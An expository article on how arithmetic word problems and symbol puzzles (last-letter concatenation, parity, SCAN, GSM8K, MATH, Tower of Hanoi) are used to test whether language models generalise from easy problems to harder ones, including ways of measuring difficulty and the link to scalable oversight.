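# Mathematical reasoning and symbolic manipulation as tests of easy-to-hard generalisation in language models

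## What does it mean to generalise from easy problems to harder ones?

Easy-to-hard generalisation is the ability to solve problems harder than any seen before. A child who has practised adding two-digit numbers on paper can also add ten-digit ones, though more slowly and with occasional mistakes, because carrying works the same way in every column. Researchers ask whether artificial neural networks can do the same. To test language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, they often use arithmetic word problems and small symbol puzzles, such as joining the last letters of the words in a list. In both, the experimenter can raise the difficulty gradually and check the answer.

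### How a language model comes to see a problem

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and predicts how the text continues. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters. If the text is a question, a well-trained model's continuation will usually contain an answer.

A model can encounter problems at several stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts well across an enormous body of general text. The model has therefore seen any exercise that appears in that text with its solution. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of a particular task, such as a few thousand arithmetic problems with worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts problems without being given solutions. A program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts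 like the successful ones more likely.

The remaining route leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A user puts a few worked examples, or exemplars, in the prompt before the new problem. This is called in-context learning, though Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, put the word "learn" in quotation marks because no parameter changes. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that one family of Google models had very different accuracy on longer problems depending on whether the models were fine-tuned or prompted.

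Exemplars can also show a model how to work through a problem. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer; some papers call it a scratchpad. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) use the example of Roger, who has five tennis balls, buys two cans of three, and must count his total. A plain exemplar gives only the question and the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought exemplar also includes the steps, in which two cans of three make six and five plus six makes 11. With such exemplars in the prompt, a large enough model writes out steps for the new problem too.

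This matters for harder problems because a longer problem can get a longer chain of reasoning steps, and so more computation. But extra computation does not seem to fully explain why the steps help. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, accuracy was about the same as with no steps.

### The test and its comparisons

The test needs a numerical measure of each problem's difficulty, d, and a cut-off, k. The experimenter shows the model only problems with d at or below k, then tests it on problems with d above k.

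In the last-letter puzzle, d is the number of words in the list. With k set at two, the prompt contains only two-word examples, such as "Amy Brown", which gives "yn". The test list has four words, such as "red, lamp, river, stone", for which the right answer is "dpre". A model that has learned to take the last letter of each word and join them in order only has to apply the same steps to more words, but one that has learned to answer with two letters will fail. Wei and colleagues ran almost the same test, with two-word names in the examples and three- and four-word names to solve.

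Suppose the model gets 60% of the four-word lists right. To interpret that figure, the experimenter also needs the model's accuracy on fresh two-word lists. If that is 98%, the model can do the task at the length it has seen, and its accuracy drops with difficulty. If it is also 60%, the model is mediocre at the task but loses no accuracy on longer lists.

It also helps to know how the same model does on four-word lists after seeing four-word exemplars. If it scores 95%, it can handle four-word lists, and the short exemplars failed to bring out that ability. If it scores 60%, the short exemplars worked as well as the long ones, and four-word lists are hard for this model.

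Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, add a model that has seen no examples of the task at all, and combine the results in one number, the supervision gap recovered:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test problems. "Easy" is the model's accuracy after it has seen easy examples, "Hard" is its accuracy after it has seen hard ones, and "Unsupervised" is its accuracy after it has seen neither. In the paper, "finetuning" also covers prompting. If the unsupervised model scores 40%, the easy-data model 55% and the hard-data model 60%, easy data recovers 15 of the 20 points gained with hard data, or 75%.

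The ratio becomes unstable when training on hard examples barely helps, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also treats the hard-data model as a ceiling, which it may not be. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, chose not to use a measure of this kind because some of their models trained only on easy problems outperformed others trained on the full range.

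Comparing a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning can change the conclusion about whether it generalised. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI models on easy chess puzzles, using difficulty ratings based on people's attempts to solve them. The fine-tuned models beat the original models across the full range of test puzzles, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about as well or slightly worse. The models could already solve some hard puzzles before fine-tuning, presumably because their pretraining data included chess games. Without the baseline, an experimenter would have attributed that skill to training on the easy puzzles.

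A result should also state how far above k the test problems lie. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorts the problems of six benchmarks into ten bands of difficulty and reports that training on one band helped less as the test band moved further away.

### Harder, longer and newly combined

Most testing in machine learning is in-distribution, meaning that the test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems and so are no harder on average. Hupkes and colleagues describe the practice that prevailed for decades, in which researchers shuffle a collection of examples, train a model on one part and test it on the rest, which it has not seen.

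An easy-to-hard test is out-of-distribution by design. A task consists of a distribution of inputs, p(x), and a rule linking inputs to outputs, p(y|x). The test replaces easy inputs with hard ones, which changes p(x) but keeps p(y|x) fixed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The test is fair because the rule stays the same, just as taking the last letter of each word works the same way in a list of four words as in a shorter list.

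Length generalisation is the special case in which harder problems are longer, with more symbols, words or steps. It is the most studied case, and many papers on it never use the phrase "easy-to-hard". But problems can get harder without getting longer. A college physics question may be shorter than a primary-school one, and the chess puzzles above counted as hard because people failed to solve them.

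Compositional generalisation means solving new combinations of parts that the learner met separately. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, separated it from the others with a single task, SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained small recurrent networks (an older design that reads its input one word at a time) on different selections of the same 20,910 commands:

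| What the networks saw in training | What they had to solve | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" alone, and other verbs in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The first row is an ordinary test, and the networks got almost everything right. The second tests length generalisation. The bottom row tests composition, and length adds little to the difficulty here, since "jump twice" calls for only two actions, far fewer than many commands the networks had already mastered. The networks had not seen "jump" next to "twice". When Lake and Baroni held back combinations of "turn left" from training instead, the best network scored 90.3%, probably because the left-turn action also appears in the output for commands like "walk left", so the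 networks had seen it in many contexts.

These categories overlap. The longer commands in SCAN also contain pairings of phrases that never occurred in training, so a model may fail on them because of length, composition, or both. The earlier scores are now out of date. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli et al., 2022) reported that a language model solved 99.7% of the long commands using a prompt that broke each command into shorter ones.

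Another related but distinct kind of generalisation is transfer between representations, where the procedure stays the same but is expressed in a different form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares this with easy-to-hard generalisation, where models are trained on three-step planning problems and tested on five-step ones, and finds that current models have more difficulty with the change of representation.

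### Harder than what?

The definition requires problems harder than any the learner has seen, and an experimenter can be certain of this only by knowing everything the learner has seen. That is easy for a network trained from scratch on a dataset the experimenter built, as in SCAN, but rarely for a language model, because pretraining text is vast and developers often keep it private. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without verifying, that the training and test data differ.

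Hase and colleagues concede that they could not rule out contamination, meaning that their hard test questions may have appeared in the pretraining data of the models they used. Some correct answers may therefore have come from memory. Randomly generated puzzles are less likely to be contaminated, since a particular random list of four names is unlikely to exist anywhere online. But the pretraining text may still have included letter-joining exercises on lists of that length or longer.

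Most results on language models therefore support a narrower statement than the definition suggests. Prompting experiments test a model on problems harder than the exemplars, and fine-tuning experiments test it on problems harder than the fine-tuning data. In either case, the model could succeed by using a skill it had already learned in pretraining. Hase and colleagues argue that the ten easy examples behind their own positive results elicit knowledge the model already has, and they do not conclude that the examples teach it new skills. The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants a useful model, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether the model worked out a general method from small cases.

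### Why researchers care

The second of those interests is older. Testing beyond the training range can distinguish a learner that has the procedure for a task from one that has only memorised answers to particular inputs. The first should handle larger problems than it saw in training, just as a program that sorts ten names can sort ten thousand, while the second will fail. *DART* (2026), a recent paper on training networks to learn algorithms, traces such work to designs like the Neural Turing Machine, which learned to copy and sort sequences and could then handle much longer ones.

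Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, tested easy-to-hard generalisation by training networks to find the shortest path through mazes on a 9-by-9 grid and then giving them 13-by-13 mazes. Their recurrent networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can be run for longer on harder mazes. Networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the large mazes. With five more repetitions at test time, and no further training, they solved more than 70%. Ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers can't be run for longer in this way, and they did worse. The improvement from extra repetitions suggests that the recurrent networks had learned something like a method, with each pass bringing the solution closer, but the method was incomplete because it still failed on more than a quarter of the large mazes at that setting.

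Generalising from short problems to long ones would also be useful in practice, because long problems are scarce. Anil and colleagues show that collections of formal proofs and mathematics solutions contain many short items and few long ones. A model that could learn to solve long problems from short ones would need far less data.

The other reason for interest is scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of supervising AI on tasks whose answers people cannot reliably check. Fine-tuning needs correct solutions, and reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that both methods assume people can judge answers reliably or build an automatic checker, which gets harder as AI systems approach and in some areas exceed expert performance. Reliable judgement is already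 difficult on tasks well below the superhuman level. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people who have doctorates, or are studying for them, get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong.

If models generalise well from easy problems to hard ones, people could label the easy problems, which they can label reliably, and leave the model to extend what it has learned to the hard ones. Sun and colleagues simulated this situation on a small scale, using competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They gave the training process human-style solutions for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

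Burns and colleagues had the same worry in mind when they studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model outperforms a weaker supervisor after training on that supervisor's labels, mistakes included. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are correct but cover only easy problems.

Experiments of either sort only approximate the situation that motivates them. Experimenters need the answers to score a model on hard problems, so they can only use problems that somebody has already solved. Hase and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort yields a reliable label, such as open problems in science. Burns and colleagues add that the pretraining data of today's models includes a great deal of competent human work, which may make good performance artificially easy to elicit. No such work would exist for tasks beyond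 any human's ability.

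## Why are symbol puzzles and word problems used for this test?

An easy-to-hard experiment needs hard problems whose answers the experimenter already knows, and most fields have few of these. Symbol puzzles are easy to supply because a short computer program can write and solve them. For example, a program that joins the last letters of two words can also join those of two hundred, so the experimenter can grade the model on long lists without showing it the answers. Mathematical word problems allow less control, but they are closer to problems people meet in life, and a program can still check the final number.

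### The standard tasks

The same few tasks recur throughout this research:

| Task | Example | Answer | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-letter concatenation | "thinking, machine" | "ge" | More words |
| Coin flip | A coin shows heads. Phoebe flips it and Osvaldo does not. Does it still show heads? | No | More people |
| Parity | Is the number of 1s in 0 1 1 0 1 odd or even? | Odd | More digits |
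| Boolean variable assignment | x = True; y = not x; z = x and y; print z | False | More lines |
| SCAN | "jump opposite left and walk thrice" | Turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk | More actions |
| GSM8K | Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each get? | 6 | More steps |
| MATH | From a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, how many different pairs can Tom pick? | 7 | A higher level, from 1 to 5 |

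Wei and colleagues made names for the letter puzzle by randomly combining the thousand most common first names and surnames. They asked for last letters because first letters were too easy for an early version of GPT-3, which got nine names out of ten right without writing any steps. Zhou and colleagues then replaced the names with lists of four to twelve ordinary words.

The coin puzzle is parity in everyday language, since the coin is reversed at the end only if the number of flips is odd. Variable assignment uses small Python programs in which each line sets a variable to true or false, and the model must report the last value. Anil and colleagues made one version in which almost every line affects the answer, so that a longer program requires more work.

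Lake and Baroni built SCAN from 13 words and six actions. No command has more than nine words, so the commands in the length test are hardly longer than many of the training commands, but they require more actions. "Jump around left twice" needs 16 actions, because "around" means turning and jumping four times. Adding "and walk opposite right thrice" brings the total to 25, above the training limit of 22.

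People wrote the problems in the other two collections. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. MATH's five difficulty levels follow the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. Level 1 marks the problems that people find easiest within each subject, so a level-1 problem in precalculus may be harder than a level-2 problem in prealgebra.

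### Control over difficulty and marking

*RLVE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, gives a compact description of a generated family of problems:

E = (I, P, R)

The template I sets the wording, the program P generates problems, and the program R checks answers. A whole number d, starting at zero, sets the difficulty. P draws the details of each problem, p, at random from a distribution that depends on d (p ~ P_d). In a sorting task, I is an instruction to put an array of numbers in ascending order, p is the array, and a larger d means a longer array.

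Ideally, d changes only the difficulty. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 puzzle generators, separates the settings that control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph, from those that affect only appearance, such as variable names. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) controls each generator's difficulty with a single number, which can be fractional. When the underlying quantity must be a whole number, such as the number of variables, the program randomly rounds up or down, so the average difficulty still rises smoothly. *DART* also mentions the option of making puzzles harder by giving the solver less information, as in a Sudoku with fewer starting digits.

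Tasks with one right answer, such as parity, are easy to mark automatically. Other puzzles have several correct solutions, so comparing an attempt with a single stored answer would mark some correct attempts wrong. *ReSyn* (2026) therefore pairs each question with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution. One verifier can check solutions to every problem in a family.

Some verifiers can also check the steps. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. A simulator replays the model's moves and finds the first one that breaks a rule.

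The program that grades these puzzles can also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and researchers built *Reasoning Gym* and *RLVE* largely for that purpose.

### A procedure that works at any size

In most of these symbol puzzles, the solver can work through the input one piece at a time, applying the same rule at each step. Anil and colleagues describe such tasks as a starting state followed by a series of changes, which can be put as:

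s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

Here s_t is the state after t steps, x_t is the next piece of input, and f is the rule for updating the state. In parity, the state is whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even, and x_t is the next digit. In variable assignment, the state is the current value of every variable, and x_t is the next line of the program. A model that has learned f and can keep applying it can solve problems of any length.

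Failure on long symbol puzzles is easier to interpret than failure on hard competition problems. A level-5 competition problem may require a trick that no level-1 problem uses, and a student who fails it may never have seen that trick. In a coin-flip puzzle, tracking the twentieth flip takes the same reasoning as tracking the second. A model that handles two flips but not twenty may have learned a method that works only on short inputs, or it may have the right method but make mistakes in carrying it out.

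Knowing the correct procedure helps experimenters work out why a model fails. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct length of the action sequence, their best network's score on the SCAN length test rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Stopping at the wrong point therefore accounted for much, but not all, of its failure.

A model can also fail a problem because it lacks the necessary knowledge, which is less likely with symbol puzzles because they require little. Shojaee and colleagues, for example, chose puzzles that a solver can work out from the rules in the prompt. But most tasks require some knowledge. Finding the last letter of a word takes some knowledge of spelling, and even small sums draw on stored facts.

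Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?*, tested how much stored arithmetic knowledge matters. They fine-tuned T5, a family of Google language models, on simple exercises such as "A=1+2, A=?" and "A=1, B=2, C=3, C=?", then tested the models on combinations such as "A=1+2, B=2+3, C=4+5, C=?". The largest model got 35.9% right. In another version, the operations rearranged strings of digits, for example joining 12 and 34 to make 1234, so the model could copy everything it needed from the question. The largest model got 86.9% right on this version. The smallest model improved only from 33.6% to 37.3%, so arithmetic was not its main problem. A less controlled task would have made it hard to tell whether arithmetic was a model's main problem.

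### A supply of hard problems

A generator can also produce more problems than anyone could memorise. Zhou and colleagues drew their words from a set of 10,000, which allows 10^16 different four-word lists.

The Tower of Hanoi doesn't have this advantage, because the standard puzzle has only one starting position and one goal for each number of disks. A model may have seen full solutions for small stacks. In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, often made around 100 correct moves on a ten-disk tower but failed a river-crossing puzzle that has an 11-move solution. They suspect the model had seen fewer river-crossing puzzles of that size or larger, because these are rarer on the web.

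Collections of real problems, such as the proofs and solutions that Anil and colleagues measured, contain few difficult examples, which an easy-to-hard test needs most. Yet a learner would need more examples of long problems than of short ones, because long problems can differ from one another in more ways.

Small samples also make the results less precise. Zhou and colleagues tested 500 lists of each length, so the standard error of each accuracy figure is at most about 2 percentage points. With only 20 long problems, it could reach 11 points. A generator can produce as many long problems as the test needs, as well as enough labelled hard examples to train or prompt a comparison model.

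### What word problems add

A second problem from GSM8K shows what symbol puzzles leave out. Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening, and this morning she got 18 fewer than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn?

The arithmetic is simple. This morning's milk was 68 − 18 = 50 gallons, the total was 200, she sold 176, and 176 × $3.50 is $616. The harder part is deciding what to calculate. The solver has to see that "18 fewer" refers to the 68 and not the 82, that all three milkings count towards the total, and that the unsold milk must be subtracted before multiplying by the price. The survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes this as identifying the operations, attaching the right numbers to them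 and translating the language into a formal structure.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that translating a word problem into an equation is an obstacle for models. They prompted models to write only an equation before the answer. This helped on one- and two-step problems, where the equation is easy to derive from the question, but it helped little on GSM8K.

A wrong answer to a word problem has more possible causes than a wrong answer to a symbol puzzle. Wei and colleagues read 50 incorrect solutions to GSM8K word problems by LaMDA, a Google model. In 46% of them, the reasoning was right except for minor faults such as a calculation error or a missing step. The other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence. If a model's accuracy falls as the number of steps rises, the experimenter cannot easily tell whether the longer calculation or the more complicated story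 is responsible.

A model can also reach the right answer by coincidence. Wei and colleagues found that this had happened in two of 50 solutions with the right final number, and a program that checks only the number would count both as correct. GSM8K requires some everyday knowledge, such as how many cookies are in a dozen. Its problems take at most eight steps, and it has no setting for making them longer.

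Generated problems can include some features of word problems. For example, Kudo and colleagues added equations irrelevant to the answer, so the model had to work out which quantities mattered. Ordinary language is harder to generate because it can express the same relation in many ways.

### Generated families and fixed benchmarks

GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of test problems for comparing models, use problems written by people. Cobbe and colleagues avoided templates when they built GSM8K because a test problem that differs from a training problem only in its names and numbers is a poor test of whether a model can solve new problems. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted problems in which the solver has to choose a method. They contrasted these with generated "plug-and-chug" questions, such as dividing 1136975704 by −142121963. Large models of the time could already answer most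 questions of that kind, but the models they tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

But a fixed benchmark becomes less reliable as it gets older. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if existing trends continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% on MATH. In 2025, Stojanovski and colleagues measured 48.5% for a model with about 3 billion. Better training explains at least some of the difference, but MATH had been public for four years by then, and its problems may have been in the models' training data.

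Shojaee and colleagues found a possible sign of such contamination in the AIME, a yearly American competition. The models did worse on the 2025 paper than on the 2024 one, even though human contestants did better on it, which suggests that it was no harder. That is what one would expect if the older problems had leaked into the training data, though it is not proof.

Generators have a different weakness, a lack of variety. Lacombe and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on a single planning puzzle, rearranging stacks of blocks, fail on minor variations of it. Their generator therefore creates new planning rules as well as new starting positions. They warn that a small fraction of their problems may contain errors, despite checks by external solvers and human reviewers. Cobbe and colleagues also estimate that just under 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a human-written set, have serious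 faults.

### Where the tests came from

The idea behind these tests is older than language models. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the ability to understand some sentences is connected to the ability to understand others. In a later example, anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks could explain this, and a long dispute followed. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the results of that dispute as inconclusive. Some experimenters found that networks failed on new pairs of familiar items, while others found systematic behaviour.

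In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) separated several abilities that earlier work had often treated as one. Two of them, which they call systematicity and productivity, correspond closely to compositional and length generalisation.

Experimenters use artificial languages for such tests because they know that the rules of the language account for every answer. A network trained on ordinary text might succeed through shortcuts and memory, or fail because the text gave it too little reason to learn the rules.

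Several tests from this period already had an easy-to-hard design. Hupkes and colleagues describe one that used nested sums written in words. Some recurrent networks could solve longer sums than those in training, but their accuracy fell quickly as length increased. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019) introduced a large set of generated mathematics questions. Its interpolation tests stayed within the range of the training questions, and its extrapolation tests went beyond it, for instance to larger numbers. *DART* cites the Neural Turing Machine and the Neural GPU. The Neural GPU learned addition and multiplication and could then apply them to longer inputs.

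Researchers also disagreed about what SCAN measured. *Jump to better conclusions* argued that a network can do well on it without strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) added tests in which every word was familiar from many contexts and only the combination was new.

In 2022, papers on chain-of-thought prompting and length generalisation used these tasks to test large language models. Wei and colleagues used coin flips and last letters, Anil and colleagues used parity and variable assignment, and Zhou and colleagues used last letters, SCAN and GSM8K. Specialised systems for SCAN had trained on more than 15,000 commands, while Zhou and colleagues put 14 examples in a prompt to show the model how to translate commands. But the experimenters no longer knew everything the model had seen.

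### The price of a clean test

Wei and colleagues call their puzzles "toy tasks". When the test problem is the same length as the exemplars, the exemplars contain the full solution method, and the model only has to repeat it with new symbols. Shojaee and colleagues describe their puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". They add that a simulator can check every step only because the puzzles have exact rules, which less structured fields lack.

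Most work lacks the features that make these tests convenient. A doctor making a diagnosis has to decide which facts matter, may not know in advance which procedure will work, and may not learn for months whether the diagnosis was right. A model could become very reliable at long symbol puzzles without any practice at handling these difficulties. Lacombe and colleagues think it plausible that skills from formal puzzles carry over to areas such as legal reasoning, but have not tested this.

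There is some evidence of transfer between more similar tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on generated mathematics puzzles. Its score rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, but only from 76.2% to 76.7% on GSM8K. Like the puzzles, both benchmarks have clear questions and checkable answers, so even the larger gain is weak evidence of transfer to work that has neither.

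## What makes one problem harder than another?

The result of an easy-to-hard test can depend on how the experimenter measures difficulty. For last-letter puzzles, list length is a fairly uncontroversial measure, since a longer list means more of the same work. Word problems and competition problems have several plausible measures of difficulty, which often rank the same problems differently. A model may appear to generalise well by one measure and badly by another.

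The most convenient measure of difficulty is the number of words. *Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) compared length with failure rate on 607 new mathematics problems, which five models attempted five times each. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, was 0.28 for the length of the question and 0.32 for the length of a written solution. Longer problems tended to be harder, but length left most of the variation unexplained. The correlations might be higher on an ordinary set of problems, because the problem writers rejected or revised any that two strong models could solve, which narrowed the range of difficulty. The length of a solution also depends on who wrote it and which method they chose.

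### A word problem as a graph

The number of calculations in a problem is a closer measure of the work it requires. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Alice has 5 apples, and Bob has 3 more than Alice. Charlie has 10 apples, and David has 2 more than Charlie. How many more apples does David have than Bob?

A graph of this problem has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to anything calculated from it. Arrows from 5 and 3 lead to Bob's 8, arrows from 10 and 2 lead to David's 12, and arrows from 8 and 12 lead to the answer, 4. Three nodes have arrows coming in, so the problem takes three steps. Its dependency depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Here the depth is only two, because the solver can work out Bob's and David's totals in either order and only the subtraction needs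 earlier results.

Now suppose that Charlie has 10 more apples than Bob, and the question asks how many David has. The problem still has four facts and three steps, but they form a single chain:

| | Original problem | Altered problem |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Bob: 5 + 3 = 8 | Bob: 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Second step | David: 10 + 2 = 12 | Charlie: 8 + 10 = 18 |
| Third step | Difference: 12 − 8 = 4 | David: 18 + 2 = 20 |
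| Dependency depth | 2 | 3 |

The original and altered problems are equally hard if difficulty is measured by counting steps, but the altered one is harder if it is measured by dependency depth. Their difficulty for a model may not match either ranking, because each result in the altered problem goes straight into the next step, while the original requires the solver to remember Bob's 8 while working out David's 12.

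The step count also depends on what the experimenter treats as a step. In parity, for example, one could count every digit as a step, or only the 1s, since a 0 doesn't change the running answer.

### Hard because it is long

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened in the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The chance of getting through n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times:

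P(success) = p^n

If a model has a probability p = 0.99 of getting each step right, independently of the others, and must get every step right, it solves about 90% of ten-step problems, 37% of hundred-step problems and under 1% of five-hundred-step problems. A longer problem can therefore be harder even if none of its steps is harder.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round to find the number of steps, H, at which the success rate falls to a chosen level, s:

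H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The success rate of a model with 99% accuracy per step falls to 50% at about 69 steps, while that of a model with 99.9% accuracy falls to 50% at about 693. On a test of single steps, the second model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher.

The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake.

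Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and the best of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Joining school problems together can have an even larger effect. In *h1* (2025), a model that solved 83% of single GSM8K problems solved only 20% of chains of three. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 57% (0.83³). Models that notice and fix their mistakes could do better than this formula predicts, but it is still a useful baseline for checking whether accuracy falls faster than length alone would explain.

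### Depth, width and shape

MathGAP is a program that generates word problems with a chosen structure. It starts from the answer, picks facts that together imply it, then picks facts that imply those, and continues until the resulting tree is deep enough. The facts at the ends of the branches become the sentences of the problem. Depth is the length of the longest path from the answer to one of these facts, and width is the number of these facts. The original apple problem has depth 2 and width 4.

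Opedal and colleagues also distinguish two problem shapes. In a linear problem, each step uses at most one earlier result, as in the altered apple problem. In a nonlinear problem, at least one step combines two or more earlier results, such as subtracting Bob's total from David's.

They tested five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, on sets of 400 problems. The prompts contained no exemplars, one-step exemplars, a mixture of exemplars simpler than the test problem, or exemplars as complex as the test problem. The linear problems had depths from 6 to 10, and the nonlinear ones from 3 to 6. To test width, they used single-step problems in which the solver adds up the fruit belonging to between 7 and 11 people.

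Accuracy generally fell as problems became deeper or wider, though Llama 3 70B solved nearly all the linear problems even at depth 10. Increasing width tended to lower accuracy more than increasing depth. Apart from the GPT models, most models did worse at adding up a long list than at following a chain of comparisons with the same number of sentences. The width problems all have a depth of one, so depth alone doesn't explain their difficulty. A single step that adds eleven numbers contains ten additions, which a finer definition of a step would count separately.

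Nonlinear problems were the hardest, and even GPT-4o's accuracy fell towards zero on the deepest ones. Most models did considerably worse on nonlinear problems of depth 3 than on linear problems of depth 9, although both have ten given facts. Opedal and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble using results they had worked out much earlier, and the models' answers did contain errors of this kind.

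The comparison does not isolate the effect of shape, however, because only the nonlinear problems contain an awkward type of sentence, in which the difference between two people's apple counts equals the difference between two other people's. Such sentences are probably rare in training data. The nonlinear results do not isolate the effect of depth either, because each extra level roughly doubles the size of the problem. Going from depth 3 to depth 6 raises the number of given facts from 10 to about 85.

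Sentence order also affects difficulty. Moving one sentence to the front of a linear problem lowered every model's accuracy, even though it doesn't change the problem's steps, depth or width. Accuracy fell more when the sentence came from the middle than when it came from near the beginning or the end.

Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, did better on nonlinear problems when they were allowed to write enough. o1-preview solved 0.25% of problems of depth 7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 76.5% with a limit of 10,000. On 100 problems of that depth with their sentences in random order, o1-preview solved 5% and DeepSeek-R1 solved 11%, even with a limit of 25,000 tokens. Each of these problems has about 170 given facts. When the sentences are in order, related facts are close together, but after shuffling the solver has to search for them.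 Shuffling changes none of the structural measures described so far.

### More operations and more distraction

GSM8K has too few long problems for a detailed study of length. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞*, estimate that most of its 1,300 test problems need three or four operations, and that only 26 need exactly eight. Their generator can produce problems with any number of operations. It draws a random graph of quantities and turns it into a story about animals in zoos, teachers in schools or awards at film festivals. They measure difficulty by the number of operations on the shortest route to the answer. Some of these operations are only implied. For instance, the solver may have to find the total number of animals in a zoo without being told to add up the numbers of each species.

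On the hardest version of these problems, without distracting facts, the 18 models varied enormously:

| Model | Operations at which accuracy first fell below 50% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | Over 130 |
| o3-mini | 70 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 17 |

The top two are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or earlier.

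For most models, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed near 100% on short problems, dropped steeply, then levelled out near zero. The formula p^n instead gives a curve that falls fastest at the start. An S-shaped curve means that each extra operation removes a larger share of the remaining accuracy than the one before, so accuracy per step was not constant here either.

The direction of reasoning also affected the results. A forward problem gives the parts and asks for the total, while a reverse problem gives the total and asks for one of the parts. Of the 18 models, 17 did worse on reverse problems in the medium version of the test, and 13 did worse on them in the hard version.

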